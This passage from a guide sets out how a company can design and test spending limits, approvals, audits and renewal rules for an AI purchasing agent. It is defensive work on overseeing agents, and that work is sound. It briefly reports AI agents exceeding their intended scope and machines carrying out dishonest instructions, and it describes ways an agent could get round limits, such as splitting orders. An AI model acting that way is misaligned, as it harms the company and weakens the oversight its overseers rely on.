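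As with human approvers, a reviewer's access to independent information probably matters more than who the reviewer is. An AI reviewer that can look up the order, the supplier's record and the user's original request may catch a mistake that the agent's explanation hides.

### What changes when the subordinate is software

Hard limits, cumulative limits and delays work on an AI agent much as they do on an employee, because they don't depend on motives. Controls that rely on a person's conscience, concern for their career or suspicion are harder to apply to AI agents.

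Agents act faster and more often than employees, which makes limits harder to enforce. An employee who misunderstands a rule might place three bad orders before a colleague notices, while an agent might place 300. A company therefore can't rely much on a monthly review and has to check orders before they go out. Software can check every order, which no manager could do.

**Limiting many agents** is also harder. A team leader can start 20 agents at once, and they have to share one cumulative limit. If they run on the same model, they are also likely to make the same mistake on the same day, but the company can then learn about all of them by testing one.

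**Complete logs** make limits easier to enforce. A company rarely knows what a buyer said to a supplier on the phone, but it can record every action an agent takes through its systems. Software can then search the records for split orders or unusual suppliers. People are worse at this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42% of respondents said they sometimes skimmed or skipped the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

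**Limits set centrally** are easier to maintain because a change applies to everyone at once. Garner Health, a health company, used a central setting to make the automatic reviewer the default for all 550 employees, according to Anthropic. A company that lowers a signing limit for people has to tell all of them and rely on them to remember it. But a wrong figure in a central setting also applies to everyone at once, which is another reason to require two approvers for any change to it.

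The supplier can change the rules too. When Anthropic introduced the new default, team plans kept any default their administrators had already set, but other users could get a different approval rule without anyone at their company deciding on it. A supplier might also replace the model behind an agent. Two years of good purchases are a reason to raise an employee's limit, but an agent's good record may be little evidence of how a new model will behave.

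**An agent has no career to lose and no legal liability**, and this is the hardest difference to deal with. Random reviews of small purchases are worthwhile mainly because they deter people, which won't work on an agent. Reviewing an agent's purchases can still be worthwhile if the company uses each mistake to correct the agent's instructions or limits, which improves all its later purchases.

People who instruct an agent have careers at stake, but using an agent may make it easier for them to be dishonest. In a Nature study, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people instructed agents on tasks in which cheating paid. They asked for more cheating when they could set the machine a general goal or give it training examples instead of telling it what to do, whether they had chosen to delegate or had to.

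The researchers also let people give instructions in ordinary language. People didn't always ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to, but the machines were far more likely than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Rules that forbade cheating on the specific task reduced this, but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may behave differently, and the results may not carry over to real work in an accounts department.

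The result still matters for segregation of duties, which relies on a colleague who might refuse to join in. If an agent that takes instructions from a dishonest team leader does the accounts work, there is no such colleague. A company shouldn't count an agent and whoever instructs it as two separate people, and that person shouldn't approve the agent's requests. The company should also keep a record of the instructions, since a manager who only says "meet the savings target" can later claim never to have asked for anything wrong.

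### Where companies keep a person in the process

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sometimes gone beyond what its engineers intended, including in its live systems. It responded mainly with the automatic reviewer, keeping people as a backup. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This is a sensible trigger, because an agent that is blocked repeatedly has probably misunderstood the task or is trying to get around the limit.

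Anthropic tells customers who make high-stakes changes to live systems that "we still recommend reviewing Claude's actions yourself". An AI company has an interest in selling agents that run without interruption, so its advice to have a person review these actions carries some weight.

Other companies let the agent finish its work without interruption before they review it. At the software company Adobe, an agent builds and checks pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished changes. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning. Both descriptions come from Anthropic, which sells the agent to both companies, and neither includes the number of errors the reviews catch.

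Reviewing the result works only if the agent can't publish, pay for anything or otherwise put its work into effect before the review, and if the reviewer has time to read the result. A developer with three hours to deliver some work told Salerno and colleagues, "I'm not going to read anything". A company that relies on such reviews has to schedule time for them.

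## Writing and testing an authority matrix for an AI purchasing agent

Suppose the company with the sample matrix has an AI agent buy everyday supplies. Employees type in what they need, and the agent chooses a supplier and places the order. It places 300 orders a day, averaging $40 each, for a daily total of about $12,000. About three of those orders are above $500, and they average $1,000.

All the figures about this company are invented assumptions. A company that copies the method needs to put in its own.

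### Step 1: limit each order

The break-even formula from earlier divides the cost of a review by the share of the money that a review saves. The company assumes that:

- a review costs $15, or 15 minutes of a manager's time;
- 2% of the agent's orders are bad;
- a bad order loses half its value;
- reviewers stop 60% of bad orders.

A review then saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6% of the order's value on average, so the average saving reaches $15 when the order is $2,500 ($15 / 0.006). Reviewing a $40 order would save 24 cents.

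If reviewers stop only 10% of bad orders, the break-even amount is $15,000, so the company should first find out what share they stop. Ten planted bad requests are enough for a rough estimate, since a reviewer who stops 60% of bad orders would refuse about six of them, and one who stops 10% would refuse about one.

### Step 2: limit the day's total

The formula alone doesn't protect the company because it treats bad orders as independent, while an agent that misreads a price list may make the same mistake on every order. It could spend $750,000 in a day on 300 orders of $2,500 without breaking the limit.

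The company adds a hard limit of $20,000 on what the agent may order alone in any 24 hours. Normal spending is $12,000, so the limit leaves room for a busy day. Orders that a person has approved don't count towards it, because one approved $15,000 machine would otherwise leave too little for routine orders such as stationery.

Suppose the agent starts ordering ten times too much of everything. Its average order becomes $400, and it reaches the limit after 50 orders. The company has bought about $18,000 of goods it doesn't need, some of which it can probably return. The finance director has to look through the day's orders before the agent can continue.

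A smaller error gets through. If the agent orders 50% too much, it spends $18,000 a day and never reaches the limit.

European payment law limits how much small payments can add up between identity checks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) normally requires two proofs of identity for an online payment, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. A payment company may skip this for payments of up to €30 if the customer's payments since the last full check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The company using the purchasing agent could similarly have someone read through the agent's orders after every $20,000, which would be about every 40 hours at normal spending.

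### Step 3: add up related orders and reserve some acts for people

Suppose the agent needs $6,000 of shelving and places three orders of $2,000. Each is below $2,500, and the day's spending rises only to $18,000, so neither limit stops the orders.

The company therefore limits orders from one supplier to $5,000 in any seven days, counting orders placed by people as well as by the agent. The first two shelving orders go through, and the system holds the third because it would bring the total to $6,000. Since that is above a team leader's limit, the system sends the request to a department head and shows all three orders together. By then the company has committed $4,000, so the department head should also be able to cancel the first two orders.

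A limit of $2,500 per supplier would have stopped the second order, but also a lot of normal buying. The agent spends about $84,000 a week. To spend that much, it needs at least 17 suppliers with a $5,000 limit and at least 34 with a $2,500 limit. If the company buys most of its supplies from three firms, it has to set higher limits for those firms, based on what it usually buys from them.

The agent could also buy the shelving from three suppliers, so the company sets the same $5,000 limit on each kind of goods.

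Some purchases need a person's approval whatever the amount. For this company, they are prepayments, subscriptions, goods it can't return, and software that would have access to its data. The company also blocks gift cards completely, because fraudsters often ask for them and the agent has no good reason to buy them.

Adding a supplier or changing a supplier's bank details takes two people, one of whom phones the supplier on a number the company already had. Similarly, the European regulation requires the full identity check when a customer adds someone to a list of trusted payees but lets the payment company skip it for later payments to them.

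The agent also can't pay invoices. Accounts staff do that after the goods arrive. US bank supervisors expect the same separation in lending. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, introduced a new lending handbook in *Credit Risk* (2026). In it, the OCC gives the example of controls that stop loan officers who can approve loans from paying out the money.

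### Step 4: decide who answers and what happens if nobody does

According to the OCC, letting one person approve loans is typically faster and makes clear who is accountable, but it is risky if that person doesn't know enough. Committees share knowledge but can slow decisions and blur accountability. For a $3,000 order of office supplies, speed and clear accountability matter more than shared knowledge, so the company names one approver for each request, with a deputy.

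The team leader whose budget will pay for an order normally approves it. If the team leader asked for the goods, the request goes to the department head instead. The purchasing manager writes the agent's instructions, so they don't approve its orders.

The approver sees these things on one screen:

- the employee's original request, in the employee's own words;
- the goods, quantity, price and supplier;
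- the last price the company paid and the number already in stock;
- the week's total for this supplier and this kind of goods;
- anything the company couldn't undo after approving.

Ordinary software fills in the approval screen from the company's records. The agent's explanation comes last, so the approver looks at the facts first.

The approval covers only the order on the screen. Similarly, under the European regulation, a customer's authentication of a payment becomes invalid if the amount or the payee changes. The regulation also lets a customer approve a batch of payments at once, and the approval then covers the total and the named payees. The department head's approval of the shelving works the same way, because it covers $6,000 to one supplier.

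If the approver doesn't answer within four working hours, the request goes to the deputy. If the deputy doesn't answer by the end of the next working day, the request lapses, because silence never counts as approval, and the software tells the employee. The agent may not try again with a smaller order or a different supplier, because that would let it get round a slow approver. In a real emergency, such as a burst pipe, a manager on call can approve a request alone unless it involves bank details, and the finance director reviews the decision the next working day.

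The company expects about four requests a day, which take an hour in total to review. If there are 40, approvers will probably start approving them without checking. The OCC tells examiners that a lot of exceptions to a lending policy could mean that the bank is taking too much risk or that the policy is too strict, while no exceptions at all can mean that the policy is too loose or vague. The company should interpret its own number of requests the same way. If approvers approve 20 orders for paper in a row, the limit for paper is probably too low.

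### Step 5: audit orders below the limit

Every day, software picks three of the orders that the agent placed alone, and someone checks them once the goods have arrived. The chance of being picked is proportional to the order's value. At normal spending, a $2,000 order has about a 40% chance and a $40 order about a 1% chance.

Three audits a day cost $45. The agent's bad orders cost about $120 a day, so the audits pay for themselves if acting on their findings prevents more than about 38% of those losses.

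Audits are most useful against errors that repeat. If the agent orders 50% too much of everything, the first day's audits should reveal it. If it makes a mistake on only one product, the audits take longer to find it, but the mistake costs less per day. On average, the agent spends about $4,000 on bad orders before an audit picks one, whether the mistake affects a tenth of its spending or a hundredth. This assumes that the auditor recognizes a bad order and that spending stays normal. Waiting for the goods to arrive adds a few days to detection.

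Once a month, the company also runs the bunching test, which looks for too many orders just below $2,500 and weekly supplier totals just below $5,000. The agent places 9,000 orders a month, but only about 90 are above $500, so perhaps ten will normally be near the $2,500 limit. A rise to 25 would be a reason to read those orders. The agent could cause such a rise without being dishonest, for example if it learned that orders above $2,500 take longer and started choosing cheaper, worse equipment.

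### How people earn higher limits

A company that raises its agent's limit after a good year is doing what many organizations do with staff, though staff rules vary a lot in how much they depend on results.

US contracting officers need a warrant, which states the most they may commit for the government. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *5801.603-1 General* requires one year's experience and a 30-question test for the lowest general limit. Limits from $1 million to $500 million require two years' experience and a professional certificate, plus a 50-question test from $25 million upwards. An unlimited warrant requires four years' experience, a test and an interview-style review board. The US Federal Highway Administration also ties its limits to levels of certification.

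Experience and tests show that someone knows the rules, but not whether their earlier contracts went well. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) comes a little closer to checking past results, because applicants should have worked on projects that match the size of the limit they want. They must also keep their certificate current.

Banks review their loan officers' work after the fact. The *RMS Manual of Examination Policies* (2024) from the FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, lists each loan officer's lending authority among the typical contents of a lending policy. It also calls for loan reviews to evaluate the lending staff. But it doesn't prescribe standard limits, so each bank decides how much a good record should raise an officer's limit.

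The Federal Housing Administration, part of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), lets approved lenders decide for themselves which loans qualify for its mortgage insurance, but it has required them to build a record first. Under archived HUD guidance, a lender had to submit at least 15 acceptable cases within 12 months. Under an older HUD handbook, staff reviewed the lender's first 30 cases after approval. In 2016 HUD began letting lenders submit the test cases after the loans had closed, according to Mortgage Daily.

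Fifteen cases are a weak test on their own. A lender that gets 5% of cases wrong would pass 15 in a row about 46% of the time. It would pass all 45 only about 10% of the time, so the later reviews matter more.

The US Small Business Administration (SBA) once let its district directors give experienced lenders a special status for up to two years, under a rule that has since been replaced (SBA, 2011). The directors looked at the lender's performance history and its "purchase rate", which reflects how often the SBA had to buy back loans it had guaranteed. When the status expired, the lender had to apply for renewal.

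### A limit tied to a measured error rate

The closest model for an agent is another part of the European payment regulation. A payment company may skip the full identity check on larger online payments if its fraud rate is low enough, and the lower the rate, the larger the payments:

| Largest payment without the full check | Highest fraud rate allowed, cards | Highest fraud rate allowed, bank transfers |
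|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A company with a card fraud rate of 0.05% could skip the check on a card payment of up to €250, but only if its software finds nothing unusual about the payment.

These limits are fairly close to what the break-even formula would give. Under that formula, halving the share of bad payments doubles the amount at which a check is worthwhile. At the highest fraud rate allowed for each amount, the expected fraud loss is 13 cents on a €100 card payment, 15 cents on a €250 payment and 5 cents on a €500 payment, so the €500 limit is about three times as strict as the other two.

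The ECB, the euro area's central bank, reports a fraud rate of 0.033% for all card payments in the EU and neighboring countries in 2024. The rate for online payments must be higher, because this figure includes payments in shops, where there is less fraud. So although 0.033% looks low enough for the €250 step, the online rate may not be.

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all online payments of that type over 90 days. Money the company later recovers still counts as fraud. An auditor checks the method and the figures at least once a year. If the rate is too high for two quarters in a row, the company loses the exemption for that range of amounts, but can regain it after one quarter with an acceptable rate.

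The weak point is deciding which payments to include. *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)*, a question to the European Banking Authority, describes contrasting views on whether companies may calculate a separate fraud rate for each range of amounts. The agent would raise the same problem, because a thousand good $30 orders are weak evidence of how it would handle a $4,000 one.

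### Raising, lowering and renewing the agent's limit

Before the agent orders anything, it drafts 300 orders and a person checks each one, which costs $4,500. At a 2% error rate, about six will be bad. If thirty are bad, the error rate is about 10% and the break-even amount is $500. The orders should cover different kinds of goods, since 300 similar orders might not reveal a mistake the agent makes with other goods.

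If the agent passes, it starts with a limit of $500, which rises to $2,500 after a good first quarter. Under the lower limit, a person reviews at most three more orders a day. Reviewing a $1,000 order costs $15 and saves about $6, so the lower limit adds a net cost of at most about $27 a day.

The company can double the limit to $5,000 if the agent's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, because the break-even amount then doubles. Three audits a day add up to about 540 in two quarters. The company allows the increase if no more than five of those audits found a bad order and at least 100 were of orders above $500. An agent that still had a 2% error rate would have five or fewer bad orders only about 4% of the time. An agent with a 1% rate would have more than five nearly half the time, which might delay the increase by another two quarters. The finance director and the purchasing manager must both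 agree to any increase.

The company should lower the limit much faster than the European regulation does, because an agent can go wrong in an hour, while a payment company has many transactions and a fairly steady fraud rate. If a month's 90 audits find six or more bad orders, the limit drops to $500 at once. This would happen in about one month in 100 if the agent's error rate were 2%, and in almost nine months out of ten if it were 10%. Any manager can stop the agent immediately, without a second person's approval.

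Lowering the limit doesn't cancel orders the agent has already placed. Similarly, under the US government's rule on contracting officers, *1.603-4 Termination*, ending an officer's appointment is never retroactive. So whoever lowers the limit needs a list of the agent's open orders, to see which the company can still cancel.

The agent's authority expires after 90 days unless the same two people renew it. It also expires if the supplier replaces the model or the company gives the agent new tools or substantially new instructions. In each case the limit goes back to $500. A limit of zero would leave staff to handle 300 orders a day, and they would probably renew the authority without looking at the audits. After a change of model, the agent also has to repeat the 300-order test.

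### The finished matrix

| Decision | Agent alone | Who else must approve |
|---|---|---|
| One order | up to $2,500 ($500 if new, changed or expired) | team leader up to $5,000, then the company's main matrix |
| All orders the agent places alone, any 24 hours | up to $20,000 | finance director, after reading the day's orders |
| One supplier, any seven days | up to $5,000, or a higher figure for regular suppliers | the person whose limit covers the total |
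| One kind of goods, any seven days | up to $5,000, or a higher figure for regular supplies | the person whose limit covers the total |
| Prepayment, subscription, goods the company can't return, software with access to data | none | department head, at any amount |
| New supplier or new bank details | none | two people, one of whom phones the supplier |
| Gift cards | never | nobody can approve this |
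| Paying an invoice | never | accounts staff, under the usual dual authorization |
| Raising a limit or renewing the agent's authority | none | finance director and purchasing manager |
| Lowering a limit or stopping the agent | none | any one manager |

If several rows apply to an order, the strictest one counts. All the company's purchasing agents share the same totals.

### What the matrix would still miss

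Most bad orders will still go through. At a 2% error rate they cost about $120 a day, or $44,000 a year, which is less than this company would spend reviewing every order.

Splitting purchases over many weeks also gets around the limits. An employee could ask the agent for $2,400 of goods from a friend's company every week, which would total about $125,000 in a year. The audits would probably pick several of these orders, but each would look normal if the goods arrived. A yearly total per supplier would at least make someone look. The higher limits for regular suppliers also leave room for unneeded orders. Suppose the company usually buys $8,000 of paper a week from one supplier and has set weekly limits of $15,000 for that supplier and for paper. The agent could then order $6,000 of unneeded paper in three parts without reaching either limit.

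The agent could also cause harm without placing an order, such as by telling a supplier by email that the company will renew a contract, or by revealing a confidential project while asking for a quote. The company can reduce this risk by letting the agent contact suppliers only through standard forms, though the agent would then be worse at negotiating.

The matrix also doesn't show what employees stop asking for. Someone whose request has lapsed twice may buy the item personally or do without it. The company could ask a few employees every quarter which purchases they stopped requesting.
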